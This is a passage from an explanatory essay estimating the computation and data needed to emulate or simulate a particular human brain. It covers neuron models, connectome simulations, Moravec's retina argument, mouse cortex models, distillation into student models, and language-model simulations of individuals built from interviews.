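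The earlier network's size depended on its design as well as on the cell. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, fitted the same simulated cell with a model designed to resemble a neuron. Each incoming spike leaves a fading trace. A small network with one hidden layer uses these traces and the current values of a set of memory units to update the units, each of which decays at its own learned rate. The model calculates the chance of a spike from the memory units. It used about 53,000 adjustable numbers to reach the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had called sufficient, compared with some 10 million in the earlier network. A variant that first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses along each branch needed 8,104.

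Carlsmith's count for the earlier network comes to about one multiplication and one addition per parameter per millisecond. If the same holds for the branched model, it needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, a thousandth of what the earlier network needed but nearly five times what the five-compartment neuron needs. Modelling all 10^11 neurons this way would take 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That overstates the need, since a layer 5 pyramidal cell is among the more elaborate neurons and most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. Modelling only the cortex's 10 to 20 billion neurons would take 1.6 to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about as much as the event-driven five-compartment model takes for the whole brain.

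The accuracy behind these numbers is also less impressive than it sounds. Both groups used a score, 0.991 out of 1, that compares a millisecond containing a spike with one that doesn't. It gives the chance that the model rates the first as more likely to contain a spike. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each spike, so a model that wrongly marked 1% of them would add about ten false spikes a second. The branched model also depends on knowing which synapses are neighbours, and Spieler and colleagues found that it got worse when they ignored that arrangement. They fitted it to a simulated cell rather than a living one. Researchers have since begun to build networks from these neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) varies the number of memory units in each neuron separately from the number of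 neurons, so it can measure how far one can substitute for the other. Its networks are trained on tasks and aren't copies of any brain.

Carlsmith also gives a general reason to expect dendrites to add little arithmetic, which he credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation that published Carlsmith's report. Much of what dendrites do amounts to adding up the inputs on one branch and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Suppose that adding an input takes one operation and applying the function takes ten. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs then needs 1,010 operations. If ten branches each do this with 100 inputs, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results, the total is 1,120. A branching tree can't have more points where branches join than it has inputs, so the total can't rise more than about elevenfold.

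The comparison is for a program that processes every input at every step. An event-driven program processes an input only when a spike arrives, and a cell with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets only about one spike per millisecond. Recomputing 100 branches each millisecond would then take over a thousand operations per spike, or about 1.1 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron. That is roughly the same as a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model, and so still near the top of Carlsmith's range.

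*An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (Amsalem et al., 2020) simplifies a detailed neuron directly by replacing each main dendrite and its branches with a single cylinder. It places each synapse on the cylinder where its current will affect the cell body as strongly as before, and merges synapses that have the same effect. Simulations ran 40 to 250 times faster, and their voltages stayed close to those of the original model. If arithmetic fell as much as running time, the computation needed to simulate a brain of 500-compartment neurons would drop from 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s to between 1.2 × 10^17 and 7.5 × 10^17, again around the five-compartment figure.

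Simpler models make larger errors when tested against living cells. Naud and colleagues (2014) tested a two-compartment model on layer 5 cells in a dish, injecting noisy current into both the cell body and the main dendrite. The model matched 50% of the spikes, or 72% after allowing for variation in the cell's response to the same input. The best models for current injected only at the cell body reached 76%, so prediction was only slightly worse when the dendrite also received current.

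### Models of whole nervous systems

A flawed neuron model might still produce a working brain if the brain's function depends mostly on its wiring. The fruit fly is the best test case because researchers have mapped its connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, using the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation for every neuron. The number of synapses between two cells set the strength of their connection, and the predicted transmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

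When its simulated sugar-taste neurons were switched on, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which the fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would trigger the feeding muscles, and activating those cells with light in living flies confirmed this. The same model identified the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. This is strong evidence that wiring and simple model neurons can account for a reflex.

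The model also treats neurons as silent until something excites them. Many real neurons fire all the time, so the model can't show what happens when inhibition quiets an active cell. It leaves out direct electrical junctions between cells, widely spreading chemical signals such as those that track hunger, and learning. A fly's response to sugar depends on how hungry it is and what it has learned, so the model represents the circuit in only one state.

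A complete wiring diagram of a nervous system isn't enough to model it completely. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could cite models with simulated bodies that reproduce particular behaviours. Modellers still lack knowledge of how each cell and connection behaves, though with so few cells they have enough computing power. When a worm model fails, researchers can't tell from the failure alone whether its neurons were too simple or its data too sparse.

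The same problem is greater in larger animals. Microscopes can now follow activity in nearly the whole brain of a young zebrafish and in about a million neurons of a mouse's cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that several zebrafish brains have been imaged at the level of synapses. But no method yet records single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Even good recordings often don't determine a model's settings, because many different settings produce the same activity.

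A circuit of about 30 neurons produces the rhythm that drives the muscles of the crab's stomach. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different cell properties and synapse strengths gave nearly the same rhythm. A rough model is therefore enough to reproduce the rhythm, but copying an individual is harder, because two models that match the activity recorded so far could behave differently when conditions change. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that the cell's mechanisms also help it move smoothly between rhythms, and that most models can't reproduce those transitions.

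### Learning

The single-neuron models described above were tested on predicting spikes over short stretches, with the cell's synapses held fixed. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the effect of an input fades within tens of milliseconds. In the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron that Spieler and colleagues fitted to the cortical cell, the memory units fade over at most 150 milliseconds by default. A model can therefore predict the spikes almost perfectly without including anything that would let the cell learn.

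Learning depends on chemistry that these models leave out, including calcium entering at synapses, chains of reactions that can take seconds or longer, and genes that switch on within minutes. It also involves physical rebuilding. In one study of adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry many of the brain's synapses, disappeared over two weeks and a similar share formed. Over 18 months, 26% disappeared and 19% formed. The reduced neurons of Amsalem and colleagues reproduce the voltage at the cell body, but the changes at a synapse depend partly on the voltage and calcium at that spot on the branch.

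Simulating slow changes takes little computation. A program that spent a million operations a day on each of 170 trillion synapses would need 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the event-driven baseline. Fast changes, such as the calcium changes discussed earlier, take far more. Carlsmith looked at candidate learning rules to estimate how much computation they need. The simplest strengthens or weakens a synapse according to whether the cells on either side fire, and takes perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update. The standard method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. A model by Benna and Fusi, which gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply it by 2 to 30. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per spike at a synapse and calls learning one of his largest uncertainties, because neuroscientists don't agree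 on how the brain does it.

That uncertainty matters much more for copying a person than for matching a person's abilities. Any rule that learns well enough would do for Carlsmith's question, but an emulation needs the rule that the original brain uses. Two rules that learn equally well can store different things from the same day, and the differences add up. A rule that changes synapses too readily would also overwrite old memories, so the emulated person could lose parts of their past as well as develop differently from the original. A rule that changes synapses too little would leave the person unable to learn anything new.

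A simplified neuron may also be unable to store some of what the brain learns. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are considerably more channels than synapses. An Izhikevich neuron has four parameters that could store changes in a cell's channels, while a fixed-parameter model with identical neurons, such as the fly model, has none. Nobody yet knows how much of a person this would discard, because current techniques are very bad at measuring changes in ion channels. Even for synapses, there is limited direct evidence that they strengthen or weaken in living animals according to the order in which two cells fire, although experimenters can reliably produce this effect in a dish.

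## Replacing whole brain regions with functional equivalents

A brain model built from simplified neurons still has to update 86 billion of them. Replacing many neurons at once with a functional equivalent, a program that does the same job by a different method, might reduce computation further. Researchers would first have to work out how the outputs of a piece of brain depend on its present and past inputs. They would then write a program or train a neural network to compute the same thing, and connect it to the rest of the model.

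A functional equivalent of a brain region is harder to build for a copy of a person than for a useful machine, because it has to produce the pattern of spikes that the neighbouring regions are wired to receive. A machine that only has to recognise faces can give its answer in any form.

### Moravec's retina argument

The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is the natural place to start because neuroscientists know its input (light), its output (spikes along the optic nerve) and roughly what it does in between. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used the retina to estimate the computing power of the whole brain.

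About a million fibres leave the retina, and in Moravec's account each one reports differences in light, over space or time, in one patch of the image. The retina therefore performs a million edge or motion detections, and repeats them about ten times a second. Robot vision programs take about 100 instructions to make one such detection, which gives

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions a second.

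The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so if it does as much computing for its size, matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, that is about a three-thousandth of what the event-driven five-compartment model needs.

The scaling factor is the weakest part of the calculation. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls scaling by neuron count in the 1980s and getting 10^13. He later preferred to scale by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that retina and brain tissue are too different for their volumes to be comparable, and favoured neuron count. Carlsmith tried mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and found factors from a thousand to a million. Applying these factors to Moravec's retina figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

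In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec explains that his figure assumes that a few hundred thousand calculations a second can do the job of a few hundred neurons. That is around a thousand calculations a second per neuron, whereas an Izhikevich neuron takes 13,000. Representing each neuron separately would take more computation, perhaps a lot more.

### Matching the retina's spikes

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith notes that it can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't appear, adapt to changes in lighting and suppress vision during rapid eye movements. An emulation would also need the spikes in the optic nerve, which a robot's edge detector doesn't produce.

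Researchers have trained neural networks to predict those spikes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) predicted how salamander cells respond to natural images. Their predictions correlated with the recorded responses at above 0.7, when the retina's own reliability was 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) captured about 80% of the variation in primate cells that a model could explain. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s respectively for each cell that sends a fibre to the brain, compared with 1,000 FLOP/s by Moravec's figure. Scaling the two networks up to the whole brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

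At that rate, a functional equivalent could take more computation than simulating the neurons it replaces. The retina has about 10^8 signalling cells, and simulating each as an Izhikevich neuron would take about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s in total. The two networks would need roughly 8 and 80 times as much for the whole retina. The comparison is loose, since photoreceptors don't fire spikes and Izhikevich's equations would model them poorly.

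But the networks are probably larger than necessary. Carlsmith notes that their size reflects early design choices, and that image classifiers handle bigger, full-colour pictures with similar amounts of computation. Some much simpler models have also done well. Nirenberg and Pandarinath (2012) modelled mouse retinal cells with little more than a weighted sum of the light followed by a nonlinear function. They estimated that the brain would match the artificial spikes to the right images 90% of the time.

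It is also unclear how good a match has to be. Stephen Baccus, who worked on the salamander network, told Carlsmith that correlation scores don't measure how much a signal matters. His example was a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes.

Even a perfect retina model would reveal little about how much computation models of other regions would need. The retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, its cells have fewer connections, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction. For these reasons, Carlsmith treats retina-based estimates as weak evidence.

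### Estimates from other skills

Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It estimates the whole brain's compute by counting the operations a machine uses to do one region's job, then dividing by that region's share of the brain. He also applied it to the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 operations per picture and includes the right label among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person does. People can recognise about ten images a second, so classifying at that rate would take 10^10 FLOP/s.

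Layers of image classifiers predict around half of the explainable variation in the activity of some monkey visual neurons, so they partly resemble the visual cortex. But the visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, activity in its first stage, V1, also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a virtual maze.

Carlsmith guesses that labelling images takes up between 1% of V1 and 10% of the whole visual cortex, though he suspects the question may not have a sensible answer and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He also allows for human-level recognition needing 10 to 1,000 times the classifier's computation, because classifiers often fail on unusual images that people find easy. Together the guesses give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

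Carlsmith lists similar estimates by others but has not checked them. The engineer Eric Drexler based his on speech recognition and translation, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil based his on software that locates sounds.

| Skill | Machine's operations per second | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges and motion (Moravec) | 10^9 | 0.001% | 10^14 |
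| Recognising images (Carlsmith, middle guess) | 10^12 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| Recognising speech (Drexler) | 10^9 | over 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating a sentence a second (Drexler) | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 |

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, quoted by AI Impacts, Drexler concluded that a machine running at one petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) would "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain". This conclusion depends on the shares in the third column of the table, since a share a hundred times smaller would give a total a hundred times larger. The method is also biased towards low figures, because it can only use skills that machines already have, and those may be the ones that need the least computation. Drexler's claim is also about what a brain can do in general, not about reproducing a particular person.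 For example, a translation program can translate well without giving the translation that a particular person would have given.

### Slack in the brain

Carlsmith gives several reasons why the brain's abilities could require less computation than even his own range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The one he most wanted to investigate further is that neurons tend to act together. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers would roughly describe the whole network at any moment. Noise may explain this. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable, probably because one neuron can't do so reliably. Digital hardware doesn't have this problem, and a model that tracked ten numbers instead of thousands of voltages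 might need hundreds of times less computation.

That saving depends on the ten numbers being enough. Experimenters record an animal during a limited set of activities, and the same neurons might vary in other ways during others, so describing the group over a lifetime could take many more than ten numbers. A person's particular memories might also lie in the small variations that the summary discards.

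Computer chips show how much counting a system's parts could overestimate the computation needed to imitate it. The V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know its design might assume one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that imitating the chip takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less. Engineers built the chip in layers so that programmers could ignore the transistors, but nobody knows whether the brain has a similar layer above the neuron. Carlsmith warns that counting at the wrong level can also underestimate the computation needed.

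Leaving out parts of the brain might also reduce the computation needed. The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, and omitting it would cut the arithmetic of the event-driven baseline about fourfold. A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum, and according to some reports their intelligence is only mildly affected, if at all. But they often have trouble controlling their movements, and some have severe cognitive impairments, so an emulation without a cerebellum might speak and move unlike the original. Carlsmith doubts that leaving parts out would change his estimates by as much as a factor of ten.

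Evolution also worked under limits that engineers can avoid. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on about 20 watts, grow and repair itself, and use slow, unreliable parts. Evolution could only modify existing designs. Some of the brain's complexity may exist only to cope with these limits.

The size of the genome also suggests that the brain's inherited design would be the easiest part to compress, since the genome can encode no more than about a gigabyte. One person's wiring takes about two petabytes by the estimate given earlier, or two million times as much. Experience and chance during growth each account for some of the difference. A replacement for a region could exploit the shared design, but it would still need whatever part of the wiring makes the region that person's own.

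### Learned models of mouse visual cortex

The best current attempts to learn what a region does use recordings from mice watching videos. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained a neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the video and from the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. They trained a shared core, which makes up most of the network, on eight of the mice. For each new mouse they left the core unchanged and fitted only the parts that handle that animal's viewpoint, behaviour and neurons. The network represents each neuron with a position in the visual field and 512 weights.

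The researchers scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation that the neurons' variability allows. A perfect model would score 1. With less than half an hour of video from a new mouse, the model's median score across neurons was above 0.65, while a model trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour to reach that score. Squaring 0.65 gives about 0.42, so the model explained roughly two-fifths of the predictable variance in a typical neuron's activity.

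It also worked on kinds of image absent from its training, such as drifting striped patches, where it scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video. Many visual neurons respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle. For the 11% with the strongest preferences, the model's estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one. The 512 weights could also be used to identify which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

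These results are impressive for a predictive model, but the model is far from able to replace a brain region. It doesn't predict individual spikes, because the microscope detected calcium, which rises when a cell fires, and sampled most of the neurons about six times a second. It covers only excitatory cells in parts of the visual system of mice whose heads were held still. Wang and colleagues name passive viewing as a limit. The network also sends nothing back to the mouse. In a working brain, a wrong response would change where the animal looked next, and so change the region's later inputs. Unlike neurons in the visual cortex, the network doesn't learn as it runs.

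*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The models can predict a neuron's activity from any mixture of video, behaviour, earlier activity and the activity of other neurons. Performance kept improving with more recordings, but increasing model size beyond 80 million parameters helped very little, so the models were limited by data rather than computing power.

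The model of that size predicted the next second of activity with a correlation of 0.25 from past activity alone, and 0.34 when it also had the video. Willeke and colleagues didn't correct these scores for the neurons' variability, so the scores aren't comparable with the 2025 results, and some of the shortfall must be noise that no model could predict. The model also inferred the mouse's gaze, pupil size and running speed from its neurons' activity, with an average correlation of 0.77. All of this behaviour was spontaneous, and the researchers don't know whether the approach would work for more complex behaviour.

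There is less evidence from deeper in the brain. Song and colleagues (2007) used the spikes entering one area of the rat hippocampus, a structure important for memory, to predict that area's own spikes while the animal performed a memory task. They reported that about 95% of their millisecond-by-millisecond predictions were correct. As with the single-neuron models, the many milliseconds without a spike make high accuracy easier to reach.

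### Whether brain cells are simpler than brains

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that this approach is probably harder than modelling neurons. He compared two routes to human-level AI. Ordinary AI has to find a substitute for everything useful a brain does, while brain emulation only has to find a substitute for a cell's signalling and can ignore the machinery that serves other purposes, such as reproduction and defence.

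Hanson reasoned that brains would be easier to model than cells only if human-level intelligence could be produced in a far simpler way than the one evolution found, and if the cells evolution used were hard to simplify. He thought this combination unlikely. People do a wide range of tasks, and even if a simple system could do each of them, doing them all might take a complex one. In the regions that researchers had managed to imitate, mainly the first stages of sight and hearing, the cells' contribution looked simple.

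Replacing a region falls between Hanson's two cases, and the results so far give his view some support. The branched model described earlier captured one of the cortex's more elaborate neurons with 8,104 adjustable numbers, whereas 80 million weren't enough to predict activity in mouse visual cortex well. But the comparison favours the neuron, because its modellers fitted a simulated cell, so they knew every input and could generate as much data as they liked. The mouse researchers had noisy recordings of some of the cells and knew only some of the inputs.

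Hanson's argument is about how hard a model is to find, and a model that is hard to find can still take little computation to run. As Moravec's essay explains, working neuron by neuron requires more computation because it rules out shortcuts that span many cells, but it also narrows the search because nobody has to discover what each circuit is for. Human researchers may choose the neuron-level approach for its easier search, while a superintelligence capable of the harder search might still prefer to replace whole regions.

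Progress in ordinary AI has weakened Hanson's premise that successful artificial systems had done only a small range of the tasks people do. Language models now write, translate, program and answer questions across most academic subjects, while nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain. The models' success is good evidence that many human abilities don't depend on the brain's own way of producing them.

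The success of language models is weaker evidence that brains are simple. AI developers trained very large networks on human-written text without working out what brain regions compute, and how the finished networks work is still largely unknown. Emulation has also received much less money and effort than AI, and it depends on scans that don't yet exist. A language model contains nothing that could replace one person's language areas by receiving spikes from that person's auditory cortex and returning what the original tissue would have sent.

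Simulated data may make up for the shortage of recordings. Beniaguev and colleagues trained their network on a detailed simulation of a neuron, and the same approach could work for a whole region. A superintelligence could simulate one person's region neuron by neuron for a while, feed it far more varied inputs than any experiment could provide, and train a less computationally demanding program on the results. This would first require an accurate neuron-level model of that region, and any mistake in that model would carry over to the replacement.

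## Training a learned model to stand in for a particular person

Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. AI developers use it to make language models cheaper to run. Beniaguev and colleagues used it when they trained a network to imitate a simulated neuron, and training a program to imitate a simulated brain region would also be distillation. The same method might produce a stand-in for a whole person that takes little computation to run.

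### Teacher and student

An ordinary image classifier learns from photographs and their labels, and the label "dog" supplies one word per photograph. A teacher model supplies a probability for every label, perhaps 80% dog, 19% wolf and 1% cat, and those numbers also carry the information that this dog looks rather like a wolf. If p_i is the teacher's probability for answer i and q_i is the student's, training adjusts the student to make

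L = −Σ p_i log q_i

as small as possible, averaged over many examples. L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

For a mind, the answers are the things a person might do next. An operator can estimate their probabilities by saving an emulation's state and running the same moment many times with different random noise, which can't be done with a living person. If the emulated person accepts a cup of coffee in 700 of 1,000 runs, the teacher's probability for accepting is 70%.

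The student could imitate either the emulation's spikes or the person's behaviour. Spike-level distillation works region by region, like the training on simulated tissue described earlier. For each region of the running emulation, a small network learns to produce the outgoing spikes from the incoming ones. It trains on complete records, unlike the partial, noisy ones available for mice.

The students may become less accurate when they run together. Each one trains on correct spikes from the teacher, but once installed it receives slightly wrong spikes from other students, which may make its own errors grow. Engineers might limit this by training each student inside the otherwise unaltered emulation and replacing the regions gradually.

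Behavioural distillation trains the student to produce what a person says and does from what they see and hear, ignoring the inside of the brain. The student can work in any way internally, so this version allows the largest savings. It is also the only version that could do without an emulation, since recordings of a living person can supply the data. In the terms used earlier, such a student would simulate the person, not emulate them.

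### How much data each version supplies

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister collected nearly a century of measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it, and arrived at about 10 bits a second. They also estimated that a single spike carries about 2 bits of information about a neuron's inputs. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second, the brain's spikes carry up to 1.7 × 10^11 bits a second, 17 billion times as much as behaviour does.

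The emulation that serves as teacher has to run much longer if the model learns from behaviour than if it learns from spikes. One person's wiring takes about two petabytes, or 1.7 × 10^16 bits, to describe, and no training method can recover that many independent bits from a smaller amount of data. Spikes could supply them in 27 hours of the emulation's life, while behaviour would take 54 million years.

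Both times are minimums. Neurons tend to fire together, so their spikes carry overlapping information, and 27 hours is probably far too short. But a student that only has to act like the person may not need the whole wiring diagram, which would shorten both times. The LessWrong memo takes a similar view, predicting without numbers that distillation will be fast and relatively cheap if the brain divides cleanly into regions whose spikes can serve as training data, and orders of magnitude more expensive if only behaviour is available.

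### The information in a lifetime of behaviour

The figure of 10 bits a second comes from tasks with a clear right answer. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries about one bit, because someone who knows the language can guess most letters from the ones before them, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the competitor takes in 65 bits, or about 12 a second.

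At 10 bits a second, seventy years of sixteen-hour days give

A person who is awake 16 hours a day for 70 years has about 1.5 × 10^9 waking seconds. If their behavior conveys 10 bits of information per second, a lifetime of it amounts to about 1.5 × 10^10 bits, or 1.8 gigabytes.

The person's wiring takes up about a million times as much. The choice of rate makes little difference to this comparison. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Even at 50, the lifetime total is only 9 gigabytes. The total may be well under 2 gigabytes, because Zheng and Meister think people need the full 10 bits a second only in the most demanding moments.

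The rate leaves out much of what people do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain-computer interfaces, explains that it measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. A stand-in for a particular person might need some of these details, since friends recognise people by their walk and tone of voice. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, who calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but notes that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. A rate a hundred times higher would bring the lifetime total to 184 gigabytes, still about a ten-thousandth of the total for the wiring.

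*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) gives an older estimate of how much people remember, based on the rates at which they gain and lose long-term memories. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments behind it. Volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, and took tests minutes to days later. Many tests were multiple choice, to detect even vague memories, and researchers often subtracted the score of people who had never seen the material. People retained about two bits for each second of study, whatever the material. Over a lifetime that comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

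Merkle thinks Landauer's estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer himself limited the claim in the title of a 1988 follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

Zheng and Meister go further and estimate an upper limit on all the information that shapes a brain. The genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, and a person who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would add less than 4 gigabytes. They conclude that the brain never needs to represent more than about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of their estimate for the capacity of its synapses. If they are right, nearly all of a wiring diagram is redundant, and a very small student model could hold everything that matters about a person.

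Zheng and Meister consider the objection that the brain also learns unconsciously from the many images reaching the eye. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens learned only about 2 bits, because the stripes limited the angles they saw to a 40-degree range out of 180, and log2(180/40) is about 2.

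The weaker point in their argument is the assumption that information enters the brain only through the genes and the senses. Chance also shapes how a brain grows, and the genome doesn't specify where each synapse forms. Nobody knows how much of that chance wiring affects what a person does. Landauer also speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than its memories need. If so, removing the surplus synapses would change how the person thinks even if every memory survived.

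### Why the record doesn't fix a person's responses

The 1.8 gigabytes measure what a person did in the situations they met. A stand-in must also respond to situations they never met, and a short record doesn't determine how the person would have responded to those. The record also omits anything the person knew but never showed, such as a secret kept for life, which may still be stored in the brain's synapses and would be revealed by the right question.

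It is impossible to list a person's response to every possible situation. A situation that varies in 200 yes-or-no ways has 2^200 versions, or about 10^60, while a person lives through about 1.5 × 10^9 waking seconds. *The Limits of Phenomenology* (2013) argues more generally that the information needed for a purely behavioural description of a complex system grows exponentially with the detail of the situations it covers, reaching about 10^60 bits for a person's responses to a sentence of text.

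But a person's responses aren't independent, so a much shorter description must exist. The same paper notes that physics limits the information in a human body to about 10^31 bits, so a model of the body would be vastly smaller than the list. The paper doesn't establish how small a good model could be, and behaviour alone can't show where a person falls in the enormous gap between 10^31 bits and Zheng and Meister's 5 gigabytes.

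A student model trained on one person's record has to rely on assumptions about how people work in situations the record doesn't cover. Two students could match the same lifetime record and still predict different behavior on a sinking ship. If engineers had a running emulation of the person to use as the teacher, they could simulate the sinking ship and see what it does, but the emulation would have to spend some time on the ship for each answer.

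### One shared model and a small individual part

The most plausible source for those assumptions is data from other people. The mouse models described earlier already combine a shared core trained on several animals with a small part fitted to each new one. A human version would have one large model of how people in general perceive, speak, learn and feel, plus a small file for each person. No published work shows that a mind divides like this. The idea is inferred from the mouse results and from biology. Zheng and Meister note that early development is roughly the same in everyone, and that human genomes differ at only a tiny fraction of sites.

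If each person's file took 2 gigabytes, files for eight billion people would fill 16 exabytes, the space of about 8,000 complete wiring diagrams. This saving would remove the main bottleneck of the event-driven simulation, which was memory.

Sharing a model would save much less arithmetic, because people have different thoughts and the machine has to run the model separately for each of them. Any reduction in operations must therefore come from the shared model being smaller than a brain.

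The scheme's weakness is that the shared model makes each simulation more typical than the person it represents. Where a person is unusual, the individual part has to override the shared model, and a small file may not contain enough information to do so. Researchers have begun to measure this effect using language models as the shared part.

### Models built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran one test of this kind with detailed data on each person, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper's current, revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. They recruited 1,052 American adults to match the country's mix of age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer talked to each of them by voice for about two hours, asking about their life story and views on society and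 following up on their answers. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes, along with a personality test, five economic games for real money and five published psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these tasks.

To simulate a person, the researchers gave the language model that person's interview transcript, or other information about them, and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview. The table gives the share of 150 survey questions on which each method matched the person's answers.

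| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same, with an open model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
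| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time, which is a reasonable ceiling for a simulation. The combined simulation reached 92% of that ceiling, while always giving the most common answer reaches 75%. Knowing about the individual closed two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency. Basic demographic facts closed almost none of it.

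The model needed little data about each person. The average transcript had 6,491 words, or about 4 kilobytes at five characters a word and one bit a character. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy to 68.7%, so most of the gain from the transcript came from facts about the person rather than their way of speaking.

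Part of the success came from looking up answers in the interviews, which stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentioned being enrolled in school probably had no boss to answer questions about. A shared model with a small file on each person ought to work this way, but survey answers are an easy case because a person's religion, politics and job predict many of them.

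Participants' choices in the economic games, where they decided how much to give away, whom to trust and whether to cooperate, were harder to predict. The researchers put each choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Simulations given demographic facts had an error of 0.27, and those given both interview and survey data had 0.29. When participants repeated the games two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Detailed personal data didn't improve the predictions, and simulations with survey answers tracked the differences between people significantly less well than simulations with only demographic facts. All the simulations made more selfishly rational choices than people do. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves but may miss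 how they act on their values when money or reputation is at stake.

This matters more for a stand-in than the survey result does, because a person's friends would care what the stand-in did as well as what it said about itself.

### Digital twins and stereotypes

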